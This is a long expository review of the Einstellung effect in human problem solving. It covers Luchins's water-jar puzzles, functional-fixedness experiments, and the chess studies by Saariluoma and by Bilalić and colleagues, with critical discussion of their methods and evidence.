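# The Einstellung effect and rigidity in experts: how familiar solutions block better ones

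## What the Einstellung effect is and what counts as evidence for it

The Einstellung effect, or mental set, is the failure to find or accept a better solution to a problem because a familiar one has already come to mind. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins made it well known in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about water jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes two of them. In the first, a person has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several more puzzles that can be solved the same way, the person gets jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 units and must measure out 20. The practised method works again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but many of Luchins's volunteers did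 not see the shorter solution, 23 − 3 = 20.

*Einstellung* is German for attitude or setting. According to Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Luchins took the definition from a 1934 work by Warren, who defined it as a set that predisposes an organism to one type of act or thought. This definition does not imply that a set is harmful. Being ready to do what worked before usually saves effort, and the Einstellung effect is the drawback of that readiness when a better option is available.

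Psychologists have several other names for the harm that earlier knowledge can do, and they do not always distinguish between them. Functional fixedness is difficulty in seeing a use for an object other than its usual one. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) describes the standard example, Karl Duncker's candle problem, in which people who have to fix a candle to a wall tend to see a box as a container and overlook that it could serve as a shelf. The obstacle in this problem is knowledge about an object, and the person may not have found any solution yet, whereas the obstacle in the water-jar puzzles is knowledge of a method that works.

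Negative transfer is a broader term for any case in which earlier learning makes later performance worse. According to *Get the unbalance right* (2026), it usually appears when people have to change a strategy they used before on the same task and the old strategy hinders the new one. A typist who switches to a different keyboard layout notices it at once because the wrong letters appear on the screen. The Einstellung effect is much harder to notice. As Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of experts*, the old method still produces a solution, so the solver has no reason to think anything is wrong. Fixation is the most general term and covers being stuck on an inappropriate idea for any reason, such as a habit, an unnoticed assumption or an example just seen.

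*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* (2018) distinguishes a short-term mental set, which people build by repeating one solution within a session, from a long-term set, which comes from expertise in a field. Luchins's volunteers had a short-term set, formed in a few minutes by solving five puzzles, so we need separate evidence to show that years of practice affect a surgeon or a chess master in the same way.

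### Telling a blocked solution from an unknown one

To show an Einstellung effect, a researcher has to establish that a person who missed a better solution could have found it if the familiar one had been absent. Otherwise, the person may have missed it only because they didn't know it or lacked the skill to work it out.

Researchers usually test for the effect with a pair of matched problems. One, the two-solution problem, can be solved by a familiar method or by a better but less familiar one. In the other, the one-solution problem, which Luchins called an extinction problem, only the less familiar method works. Bilalić and colleagues built such a pair from a chess position. In the two-solution version, White can win by "smothered mate", a five-move checkmate that every serious player learns, or by a less familiar checkmate in three moves. In the one-solution version, a single black bishop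 has been moved so that it guards a square the smothered mate needs, but the three-move win still works. If a player misses the three-move win in the first version and finds it in the second, ignorance is not a plausible explanation for the miss. Bilalić and McLeod told players who had done this that the short win had also been available the first time, and one of them replied, "No, it is impossible."

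Researchers can make the comparison between groups or within one person, and the two designs do not prove quite the same thing. Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 chess experiments, which came first, compared two matched groups of six players. One group got positions with both solutions, and the other got similar positions without the familiar one. The second group did far better, which is good evidence that the familiar solution hurt performance on average. It does not show that any particular player who failed knew the winning idea, and Bilalić and colleagues criticize the experiments for that reason. In their own study, they gave the one-solution version to the players who had missed the better move.

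The within-person check also has a drawback, because those players have already spent time on a nearly identical position, which could have helped them. Instead, it seems to have slowed them down. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that players who came fresh to the one-solution position solved it in 37 seconds, while comparable players who had first seen the two-solution version took 78 seconds. The earlier exposure therefore makes the check, if anything, stricter.

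The one-solution problem serves different purposes in the water-jar and chess experiments. Luchins gave it to people who had practised the long method, and many of them failed it. Their failure was the sign of rigidity, because people without the practice found the problem easy. In the chess experiments, players show rigidity when they miss the better solution to the two-solution problem, and success on the one-solution problem shows that this solution is easy to find. The chess result is therefore the milder form of the effect. Bilalić and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but add that it would be astonishing if expert players could not find a three-move checkmate with no familiar solution in the way.

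The matched pair shows that the familiar solution made the difference, but by itself it cannot show whether that solution blocked the search for a better one or merely ended it. People given the two-solution problem already have a satisfactory answer and may sensibly stop, while those given the one-solution problem have to keep looking. How well a study can separate blocking from stopping depends largely on its instructions. Saariluoma asked for a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave players little reason to look beyond the first one they saw. Bilalić and colleagues asked for the shortest win, set no time limit and had players think aloud, so the researchers could tell whether the search went on.

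The better solution also has to be worth looking for. Shulman complained in 1951 that the water-jar puzzles don't meet this condition, because the long method takes a practised person only a few seconds and looking for the short one would probably take more time than it saved. Someone who keeps using the long method may therefore be behaving reasonably.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers favour chess for this work largely because it has a good measure of skill. A player's Elo rating is based on results against opponents of known strength. In the studies by Bilalić and colleagues, the scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Candidate masters (2000 to 2200) are about three standard deviations above the average rated player, and grandmasters (above 2500) are at least five above. A player has almost no chance against someone three standard deviations stronger.

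Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a particular field, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. An eloquent astrologer with many clients does not meet the performance requirement. Few professions have an objective measure of such performance, so researchers who study doctors, engineers or analysts often have to settle for years of service, credentials, the opinion of colleagues or a test of knowledge.

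Years of experience are a weak measure of expertise because people stop improving. Larrick and Feiler note that ten thousand hours of routine cases do not challenge anyone, while some chess players have reached grandmaster level in about 3,000 hours. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, clinicians had to detect maceration (skin softened by moisture) around wounds. A relevant formal qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis were associated with higher accuracy, but work experience made no significant difference.

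In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) brought together 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields in six workshops. Participants rated how well they expected one another to answer factual questions from their field, then answered the questions themselves. The ratings followed years of experience fairly closely, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, but they predicted accuracy poorly, and none of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. The groups were small, though, with 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions each, and in the final round five of the six correlations were in the expected direction, one of them only barely. A modest link between reputation and accuracy could well exist and go undetected in a study of this size.

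A test of knowledge may not measure the skill that an experiment requires. In a 1998 experiment by Wiley, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse at a word-association task when the words misleadingly suggested baseball. Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were experts on baseball, not word association, so the result shows that knowledge can interfere with a task but not that experts are rigid in their own field.

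Where nobody knows the right answer, as with film reviews or prison sentences, researchers have looked for signs of skill in the judgements themselves. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, use a ratio called the CWS index:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers differ between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the same case is repeated. A good judge should score high on the index. Weiss and colleagues checked it on tasks that have right answers, and its rankings correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.68 for golf putting and 0.46 for mental arithmetic. They note that a high score does not guarantee correct judgement. This is a serious limit for the study of rigidity, because a judge who reliably marks down every unfamiliar solution could score very well. Agreement with colleagues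 is no safer as a standard, because people can agree on a poor answer. If a whole profession shares a mental set, the one member who recognises the better solution will appear to be wrong.

Two studies can therefore seem to contradict each other when they do not. One could find that rigidity rises with years in a job and the other that it falls with measured skill, because the people who have worked longest are often not the most skilled.

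### Why experts might be rigid, and why they might not

Two lines of research lead to opposite expectations about whether expertise makes people rigid. Studies of how people acquire skills find that practice turns slow, deliberate steps into fast routines that start almost automatically and are hard to stop. An expert who meets a familiar type of problem would then be expected to give the usual response even when the case calls for another. Robert Sternberg, whom Bilalić and colleagues quote, counted increased rigidity among the drawbacks of expertise. A related argument concerns schemas, the organised knowledge people use to recognise a situation and decide what to do. Larrick and Feiler, drawing on work by Erik Dane, describe how experts can fit every case, routine or novel, into their existing ways of thinking. This is called cognitive entrenchment, meaning that the expert's schemas have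 become so stable that they are hard to revise.

Research on experts in their own fields suggests the reverse. With experience, people learn more methods and finer distinctions between situations. Where a novice chess player sees a king in the corner with a queen and a knight nearby, a master also sees the bishop on the far side of the board that spoils the usual attack. On this view, more expertise should make a person less susceptible to the Einstellung effect, because experts notice the details that call for a different solution.

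Testing these expectations against each other requires comparing how well people do with the familiar solution present and without it, and seeing how that difference changes with skill. Counting who finds the better solution isn't enough, because stronger players find more good moves of every kind, so a higher success rate on two-solution problems might reflect only greater skill. A solution that is obscure to a club player may also be commonplace to a grandmaster, who then faces no conflict between a familiar idea and an unfamiliar one. Bilalić and colleagues designed one of their experiments around this objection.

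### Three ways to fail

"Rigidity" can refer to failing to find a better solution, failing to accept one when it is presented, or failing to revise a method after conditions have changed. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may never have thought of the right disease, may have dismissed it when a colleague suggested it, or may have held on to a reasonable first opinion after new symptoms had undermined it. The doctor would have needed different help in each case, although the outcome for the patient is the same.

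People can see a better method and still not use it. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022) reports an experiment in which 67 American undergraduates learned by trial and error to click on two squares and then a triangle. On half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking it straight away counted as correct. Sixty of the students (89.6%) kept to the full sequence on at least half of these trials. The researchers then showed 34 of the students a video of somebody using the shortcut. Most then used it, but ten (29.4%) still did not. Those ten had seen the better method, so not knowing about it cannot be the reason. They may have thought they were not supposed to use it, and the researchers could not rule this out. They were also students with a few minutes' practice and no professional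 judgement at stake. Experts can also reject a good idea of their own. In one of the chess experiments, most of the players mentioned the right plan and then discarded it.

A test of whether people accept good solutions also needs wrong ones, because someone who says yes to everything will accept every good solution without showing good judgement.

Failure to revise arises when the old method stops working or starts to give worse results, as when researchers changed the rules of bridge for experienced players. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn call such cases forced switches. In what they call optional switches, the old method still works but a better one exists. People are generally good at forced switches once they have feedback that the old method has failed. A professional who adapts quickly to a new regulation may therefore still spend years overlooking a better way to do something that already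 works.

Computer programs now also present experts with solutions. Some of these are unconventional, meaning they differ from what practitioners in the field normally do, whether or not they are correct. Do experts judge unconventional solutions less accurately than we would expect from their record on conventional ones?

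## Laboratory experiments with puzzles

### The water jars

Luchins gave his puzzles in a fixed order. After an easy example, volunteers solved five practice problems that only one long method could solve. With the jars labelled A, B and C, the formula for this method is:

B − A − 2C

The puzzle with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units is of this kind. Two-solution problems came next. In the one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, the short method is A − C. In another, with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, it is A + C. The one-solution problem followed, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The long method leaves 42 units (76 − 28 − 6), and only A − C gives the right amount (28 − 3 = 25). Luchins ended with two more two-solution problems to see whether people would go back to the long method.

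According to Bilalić and colleagues, over 80% of the volunteers missed the short method on the first two-solution problems. They also cite a 1959 book by Abraham and Edith Luchins, in which 64% of people who had done the practice problems failed the one-solution problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had not. The rates varied between samples. In one group of college freshmen from Luchins's 1942 monograph, Shulman reports, the long method accounted for 77% of answers to the first pair of two-solution problems and still more than 60% on the last pair, although the one-solution problem had come in between.

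The difference between 64% and 5% may somewhat overstate the harm done by practice. The control group started with the two-solution problems, which people without practice usually solve by the short method. Most of the group had therefore just used the method that the one-solution problem required.

Besides warning people "Don't be blind", Luchins and Luchins tried replacing the numbers on paper with real jars and liquid, in case the abstract arithmetic was causing the trouble. Shulman reports that this had little success.

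Luchins also claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this claim on 81 American undergraduates, who first solved between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems | Solved the one-solution problem |
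|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

One practice problem was enough to stop most students from using the short method when the long one also worked. After five practice problems, the number Luchins used, every student could still solve a problem that required the short method. The failure rate on that problem came close to his 64% only after forty practice problems.

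The groups were small (the percentages imply 9 to 21 students in each), so the individual figures are rough, but the overall decline with practice was large and statistically significant. Luchins had tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling, many of them children, while Crooks and McNeil tested students at a private university. This may explain part of the difference in their results. The 64% figure will not hold for every group.

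### Boxes, pliers and string

Experiments on functional fixedness test whether an object's familiar use, rather than a practised method, blocks a solution. In the candle problem, where a box has to serve as a shelf, Duncker gave some people empty boxes and others boxes that held things such as tacks. All seven people with empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven with full boxes did. He found similar differences in problems that required an unusual use of a gimlet (a small hand drill), a pair of pliers or a paper clip.

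In 1952 R. E. Adamson criticized these experiments for their small groups and repeated three of them. In the candle problem, 24 of 28 people (86%) succeeded with empty boxes and 12 of 29 (41%) with full ones. Duncker's result for full boxes had been 43%, so Adamson's larger sample supported his finding.

Norman Maier's two-string problem, from 1931, is another standard example. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. Maier was interested in one solution, which is to tie a heavy object, such as a pair of pliers, to one string and set it swinging, then hold the other string and catch the first as it swings back. Of 61 people, 39% found this solution without help, 38% found it after hints, and 23% never found it.

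Maier's result is weaker evidence for functional fixedness than Duncker's because he did not compare people who thought of the pliers as a tool with people who did not. His participants may have struggled simply because the problem is hard. Birch and Rabinowitz provided a better test in 1951. They had people complete an electrical circuit with either a switch or a relay, then gave them both objects for the two-string problem. For the weight, most people chose the object they had not just used. This shows that recent use affects how people see an object, but the effect hardly hindered these people, since the other object worked just as well.

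Functional fixedness also seems to require knowledge of what an object is for. In a version of the box task for children, six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support after seeing it used as a container, but five-year-olds were not.

The effect may be confined to fairly easy problems. According to Munoz Rubke (2018), misleading knowledge about an object's function makes people get stuck on simple puzzles but plays no role in harder ones. People with better intuitive physics and motor skills were less prone to the effect, while creativity made no difference. Hard puzzles may differ because they have several other obstacles, so recognising an object's unusual use is not enough to solve them. If so, we may not learn much from the candle problem about the problems professionals find difficult.

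### Sets that come from instructions or from words

People can also acquire a mental set by being told what to do. *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* describes an experiment with six water-jar problems. The first three required a long formula, while the last three also had simpler solutions. The researchers correctly told some participants that the same formula would solve all six. These participants worked quickly but failed to use the simpler solutions. They reported keeping the formula because it was fast and convenient, and more often reported doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Both reasons are different from being unable to see an alternative.

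In *Mindset changes lead to drastic impairments in rule finding*, ErEl and Meiran (2011) studied a more general effect of following instructions. Participants saw pairs such as "A8" on a screen and pressed one of two keys. They had to work out the rule for choosing a key from feedback on whether each response was correct. Some had first applied a different rule that the experimenter gave them.

Applying the given rule just once slowed participants down. They needed 72 trials on average to find the new rule, compared with 42 for people who started straight away. People who only heard the given rule as an example needed 38, so knowing about it did not slow them down. In another experiment, participants who first applied a rule about circles and lines needed 111 trials to find one about letters and digits, compared with 55 for people who did not do the first task.

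The old rule in this last experiment concerned circles and lines, so it could not have been a tempting answer to the new problem. ErEl and Meiran conclude that following a given rule puts people in a frame of mind badly suited to finding one. Their effect is therefore broader than the Einstellung effect. Its size is uncertain, because the groups had only 10 or 12 people each and they assigned people by order of arrival instead of at random.

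Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Accessibility Is Associated with Reduced Experience-Induced Heuristic Fixation*, looked at whether rich associations between words protect against a mental set. They gave 30 students three Chinese characters at a time and asked for a fourth that forms a word with each. For example, 从 combines with the characters for "head", "army" and "this" to form words meaning "from the beginning", "join the army" and "from then on". The students first solved a few items with the same answer, then got one that repeated two of the characters but had a different answer. They solved 25.2% of these final items, compared with 40.9% of items without the misleading practice.

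Some of the answers were characters that form many common words, which made them easier to recall. More practice with the wrong answer did not significantly affect performance on these items, but it reduced the average score from 1.27 to 0.70 out of six on items whose answers were harder to recall. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that easily recalled knowledge weakens fixation.

The evidence for this is thin. The accessible items were easier to begin with, and their advantage nearly vanished when the researchers compared performance on the same items with and without practice. In that comparison, strong misleading practice lowered performance by 7.2 percentage points on the less accessible items and 6.7 on the accessible ones. Accessibility was also a property of the items, so the experiment does not show that people who know more are less fixated.

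### Is it a mistake to keep a method that works?

Using the long method on a two-solution problem is a mistake only if the shorter one was worth looking for. Suppose that a search takes s seconds and has a probability p of success, and that the shorter method would save t seconds on each of n remaining problems. Considering time alone, the search is worthwhile if

p × t × n > s

In Luchins's experiment, n was small because only a few problems remained. Volunteers also had reason to think p was low, since the previous five problems had no short solution. Keeping the long method may therefore have been sensible. It would be much harder to defend in a profession where someone will use a method thousands of times.

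Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, reanalysed Luchins's data and found that a model in which people make good use of limited time could explain all the effects he observed. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* makes the related proposal that people seem rigid because they avoid the mental effort of representing details and of switching to another way of representing a task.

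Shulman's objection that the short method saves too little time may be too harsh, since Crooks and McNeil's students still took 18 seconds on the last of forty practice problems. To avoid this problem, Shulman designed a task in which the better solution was clearly worth finding. College freshmen had to trace paths through mazes while seeing the paper only in a mirror, which reverses left and right. The first maze took some of them as long as ten minutes. In the first six mazes, only a long zigzag path led to the goal. The next two also had a short straight path that took only a few seconds to trace.

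Of the 22 students who began with the mirror, 20 took the zigzag path in the first of these two mazes and 19 in the second. In the next maze, the zigzag path was blocked, but 15 students still took it, and at least 12 of them drew through the block without noticing it. Every student who had kept to the zigzag said afterwards that they had not seen the short path. The two who avoided the zigzag from the start had looked over the whole maze before they began to draw.

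These students were tired and finding the task unpleasant, and a glance at the maze would have spared them a lot of work, so the saving was not small compared with the trouble of searching. A defender of the efficiency argument could reply that the students sensibly stopped inspecting the mazes after six in which inspection gained them nothing. This could explain why they stopped looking, even though stopping left them with much more work.

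Difficulty alone did not cause the effect. Another 22 students traced the mazes without the mirror first, then traced a second set with it. In the second set, only one took the long path when a short one was open, because the students now expected a short path to appear.

Rewarding speed does not necessarily help people solve a puzzle. In 1962 Sam Glucksberg offered some people cash prizes for solving the candle problem quickly. When the tacks were in the box, these people did worse than people who were offered no prize. This suggests that lack of effort does not explain why people miss the solution.

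An old solution can influence people even when they are looking for another one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* discusses recordings of people thinking aloud while they looked for a different solution to water-jar problems. They kept starting with the wrong element.

Failure on the one-solution problem is stronger evidence because the method people keep using gives the wrong answer, so they have not simply settled for a good enough solution.

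Failure can have causes other than the mental set. Luchins gave one class of schoolchildren the problems as a speed test and told them the results would affect their grades. Only three of the 98 children solved the one-solution problem, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% under ordinary conditions. Some children were in tears, so fear and lack of time probably contributed along with the mental set.

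Binz and Schulz's model also covers the experiments with time pressure, so even these failures could come from a strategy that works well on average. Such a strategy can still make a person miss an easy solution in a particular case. Researchers can at least make clear which solution they want. In *Mind the Trap*, participants were told to use the simplest and shortest solution, so a correct but long answer did not meet the task's requirements.

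### Minutes of practice

The people in these experiments were not experts in the puzzles. Bilalić and colleagues say that Luchins's volunteers can "hardly be characterized as 'experts'" after solving a few introductory problems. Even the students who solved forty practice problems for Crooks and McNeil probably spent less than half an hour on them. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* describes this kind of mental set as a temporary by-product of learning a procedure.

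Luchins's volunteers also practiced just one formula, on problems chosen so that no other would work, whereas doctors and chess players learn many methods.

It would be risky to extrapolate from Crooks and McNeil's results that thousands of hours of practice must make people extremely rigid. Some theories they discuss predict that flexibility returns once a method becomes automatic, because the person then has attention to spare for thinking about the task. They saw no sign of this, but they stopped at forty problems.

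## Chess problems with a familiar and a better solution

Serious chess players learn the standard checkmates early and use them for years. Chess problems therefore let researchers study habits people have built up over a long time in their own field, rather than a formula they practised a few minutes earlier.

### Saariluoma's experiments

Bilalić and colleagues describe a chess version of Luchins's test that the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave to 12 players in 1990. The players first solved four problems by smothered mate, a well-known way of checkmating with a knight. They then saw a position in which smothered mate still worked but there were also two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 players missed both. Saariluoma next had half of the players practise one of the shorter solutions and half the other, and showed everyone the position again. Each group now had a new mental set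 and used the solution it had just practised, overlooking the other one.

Saariluoma compared two matched groups of six players and found a similar result. When the familiar solution was available, players chose it 67% of the time and the best solution only 11% of the time. When a change to one piece had disabled the familiar solution, players found the best one 69% of the time.

*Chess*, a column in The Independent, describes one of Saariluoma's positions. The position has a checkmate in four moves, but good players quickly see a smothered mate in five and tell the experimenter that there is no faster win. The faster mate starts with the same two moves, but on the third the knight captures a piece with check. Players normally examine captures and checks first, so this move is hardly obscure. The column says that even strong players may deny that a quicker win exists after the experimenter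 has told them about it, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

Saariluoma (2001), in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, calls smothered mate a "thought model", meaning a familiar arrangement of pieces and the moves that go with it. A player who recognises the arrangement considers the moves that would carry out the plan or prevent it, and ignores nearly everything else. Players need some such shortcut because a chess position allows far more sequences of moves than anyone could search.

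The 1990 experiments did not settle whether the effect extends to very strong players. Only three of Saariluoma's players had a rating above 2100 on the American scale, which is comparable to Elo. The two who did not fall for smothered mate the first time were a master and a grandmaster. This suggests that great skill may protect against the effect, but two players are too few to establish it.

### Checkmate in five moves or three

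Bilalić and colleagues tested 34 players rated 3 to 5.5 standard deviations above average. They left out the practice problems because players at this level already know smothered mate. Any mental set therefore came from the players' own chess experience.

In the position they used, the smothered mate goes as follows:

1. White's queen gives check, and the black king moves into the corner.
2. White's knight gives check, and the king steps back out.
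3. The knight moves so that it and the queen both give check, and the king returns to the corner.
4. White sacrifices the queen on the square next to the king, where a black rook has to capture it.
5. The knight gives check again. The rook now blocks the king's escape, so this is checkmate.

The three-move win starts with the same queen check. On the second move, the queen goes to the edge of the board, where it threatens checkmate on two squares, and Black cannot defend both. This move may be harder to notice because it is not a check, whereas every White move in the smothered mate is. Players also have to imagine the position after the first move to find it, because both solutions begin with the same move.

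In the one-solution version, the relocated black bishop guards the square that the knight needs on moves two and five.

The 34 experts started with the two-solution version, and those who missed the short win then tried the one-solution version. Another 24 lower-ranked players, in Classes A to C, saw only the one-solution version.

| Group (number of players) | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win, two-solution version | Found it, one-solution version |
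|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | not tested | 0% |

All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Everyone who missed the shorter win found it once the smothered mate no longer worked.

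Bilalić and colleagues also showed the two-solution version to several players below candidate master, and none of them found the short win. Experts did worse than they could without the smothered mate, but no worse than amateurs facing the same position. These results do not support the popular idea that a beginner can see what an expert overlooks.

All six grandmasters found the short win, but six players are too few to show that grandmasters are immune to the Einstellung effect. Success clearly rose with skill. In the curve the researchers fitted to the results of all 34 experts, every 100 rating points multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 3.67. According to the curve, a typical grandmaster has a 64% chance of finding the short win, compared with 32% for an international master, 12% for a master and 1% for a candidate master. If 64%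 is right, all six grandmasters would succeed about 7% of the time.

The experiment also used only one position, in which the better solution was better only by the rules of the task. In a real game, a player who chose the smothered mate would still win. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that both sequences force checkmate, which is why they asked for the shortest win instead of the best move.

### The three-standard-deviation estimate

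To measure the effect, the researchers looked for weaker players who did about as badly without the familiar solution as the experts did with it. International masters found the short win 50% of the time when smothered mate was also available, compared with 63% for Class A players when smothered mate was not available. In the same comparison, masters (18%) did about as well as Class B players (13%), and candidate masters did no better than Class C players (both 0%). The weaker group in each pair was rated three standard deviations, or about 600 points, below the stronger one. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to the level of these weaker players.

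These comparisons depend on very few people. The 13% for Class B is one player out of eight, and the 18% for masters is two out of eleven. The match between candidate masters and Class C players is especially weak, because nobody in either group succeeded. The task may simply have been too hard for both groups, so the candidate masters' true loss could be larger or smaller than three standard deviations. Grandmasters all succeeded, so this method shows no loss for them.

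Only the experts had a satisfactory answer to settle for, so the estimate includes any loss from giving up early as well as any loss from being unable to see the alternative.

### Did the experts stop too soon?

Experts who found the shorter solution searched for about as long as those who missed it. After noticing the smothered mate, the successful grandmasters took a median of 7 seconds to find the shorter solution, the international masters 9 and the masters 10. Among those who missed it, international masters looked for 9 seconds before settling on the smothered mate, and masters and candidate masters for 8. Bilalić and colleagues take this as evidence that the stronger players did not succeed simply by trying harder.

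However, eight seconds is a short time to spend on this problem. When the same players tried the one-solution version, international masters needed 23 seconds on average, masters 44 seconds and candidate masters 120 seconds. These times are not directly comparable with the eight seconds, because they include working out that the smothered mate fails, and because seeing the two-solution version first seems to have slowed the players down. Even so, the candidate masters probably stopped well before they would have found the short win if there had been no competing solution.

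The players had unlimited time and had been clearly told to find the shortest win, so they had a reason to continue. They may have stopped because they had no sign that their answer was wrong. If so, part of the harm came from falsely sensing that they had finished searching. The experiment does not show how many candidate masters would have found the shortest win if the researchers had made them search for another two minutes.

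The Independent describes players who deny that a faster checkmate exists, which suggests that more time would not always help. Stronger evidence comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who recorded players' gaze and found that players kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate while they believed they were searching for alternatives.

### Choosing the best move

The second experiment was closer to ordinary play. Bilalić and colleagues asked a new group of 36 experts for the best move in five positions, with up to five minutes for each. Three of the positions came from Saariluoma's work. In each, a familiar move appeared to give a clear advantage, but a less familiar move was better. In the first position, for example, the familiar move is a knight check that wins a rook for a knight, while the better move is a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate two moves later.

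As before, experts who missed the better move then tried a version in which it was the only solution, and all of them found it. The comparison group was the 24 weaker players from the first experiment. The table shows success rates for the first four positions combined and for the third alone.

| Experts, and the weaker group three standard deviations below | Four positions: experts, two-solution | Four positions: weaker group, one-solution | Third position: experts, two-solution | Third position: weaker group, one-solution |
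|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters and international masters; Class A | 92% | 91% | 75% | 100% |
| Masters; Class B | 69% | 66% | 67% | 88% |
| Candidate masters; Class C | 35% | 47% | 13% | 50% |

Across the four positions, the experts again performed much like players three standard deviations weaker. This supports the first estimate with more positions and different experts, although the comparison used the same weaker players.

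The third position matters more than the average result because its familiar move, a rook capture, loses the game by force. Experts who chose it made a serious mistake. A quarter of the grandmasters and international masters missed the better move. Candidate masters who had the familiar move available found the better one much less often than average players who did not, which implies a loss of more than three standard deviations in skill. The comparison is rough, with only eight to twelve people in each group, but it answers the objection that people in these experiments merely fail to save a little time.

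The third position was also the only one of the four in which every expert noticed the familiar move first. In the others, some experts saw the better move immediately, without first thinking of the familiar one. Over the four positions, this happened in 50% of cases for grandmasters and international masters, 25% for masters and 9% for candidate masters. The average of three standard deviations includes these cases, so it may understate the effect on players who had the familiar move in mind.

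The fifth position was much easier, and the familiar solution did not keep any expert from finding the better one. Every weaker player solved the one-solution version, but fewer than half of the Class C players found the better move when the familiar one was also available, so average players did show an Einstellung effect. Whether a familiar solution blocks a better one seems to depend on how hard the better one is for that person to find.

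### Flexibility or better knowledge?

Many experts saw the better move immediately, which suggests that the rarer solutions were more familiar to the stronger players, who may have needed little flexibility to find them.

Bilalić and colleagues respond by excluding those cases. In the first, second and fourth positions, grandmasters and international masters who did not see the better move at once found it later in 11 of 12 cases (92%). Masters did so in 13 of 24 cases (54%) and candidate masters in 11 of 32 (34%). In the third position, where nobody saw the better move at once, the players who found it had an average rating of 2357, compared with 2242 for those who did not.

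This is good evidence against the claim that the strongest players avoided the conflict. The difference in knowledge remains, however, since a player can know a pattern well and still think of it second. In the first experiment, candidate masters also needed about five times as long as international masters to find the short win when no familiar solution was available, so they would be expected to find it less often in a search of eight or nine seconds. Their lower success rate could reflect slower search, greater susceptibility to the familiar solution, or both.

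Bilalić and colleagues explain flexibility partly by knowledge. They propose that experts first recall a solution and then briefly search for a better one, and that the strongest players are better at both steps. On this view, it would be a mistake to control for superior knowledge when comparing players, because that knowledge is what makes experts flexible. Their third experiment, on plans that players had good reason to reject earlier, tried to make the players' knowledge more equal.

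### Experts' predictions about other experts

The researchers also asked 12 experts, with an average rating of 2231, to predict how many players would find the better solutions. The experts had already seen both solutions to the smothered-mate problem.

The experts expected 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find the short win in that problem, but only 50%, 18% and 0% did. One expert told the researchers to find a harder problem because "No Master would miss" the shorter solution. For the four harder positions in the second experiment, the same experts predicted success rates of 97% for grandmasters and international masters, 89% for masters and 73% for candidate masters. The actual rates were 92%, 69% and 35%. The predictions were too high for every group, but closest for the strongest players.

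Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts underestimate the power of the Einstellung effect. But the experts may have overestimated their peers because any solution looks easier once a person knows it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed predictions for equally difficult problems without a familiar solution. If experts overestimated their peers just as much on those, the error would not be specific to mental set. Either way, an expert who knows the better solution is a poor judge of how easily a colleague could have found it.

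### Later tests

Bilalić and colleagues tested the smothered-mate position again with two new groups of candidate masters. None of those who saw the two-solution version found the short win, while all of those who saw the one-solution version did. This repeats the most striking result of the first experiment. The one-solution group had not seen the position before, so earlier exposure cannot explain its success. But the test was small, with only five players in the two-solution group according to Bilalić and McLeod. It also came from the same research team and used the same position, so it cannot show how far the result extends to other problems.

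Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold independently tested the effect in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), with 17 experts and 17 novices. They compared positions in which the familiar move was good but not the best with positions in which it was a clear blunder. As Bilalić and McLeod describe the results, a good familiar move kept both groups from looking at the parts of the board that would have led them to the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative.

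The experts dealt successfully with blunders, but strong players chose a losing move in the third position of the 2008 study, probably because its flaw was harder to see. An obvious blunder gives the player a reason to keep searching, while a move that loses only after several accurate replies can look like a good solution.

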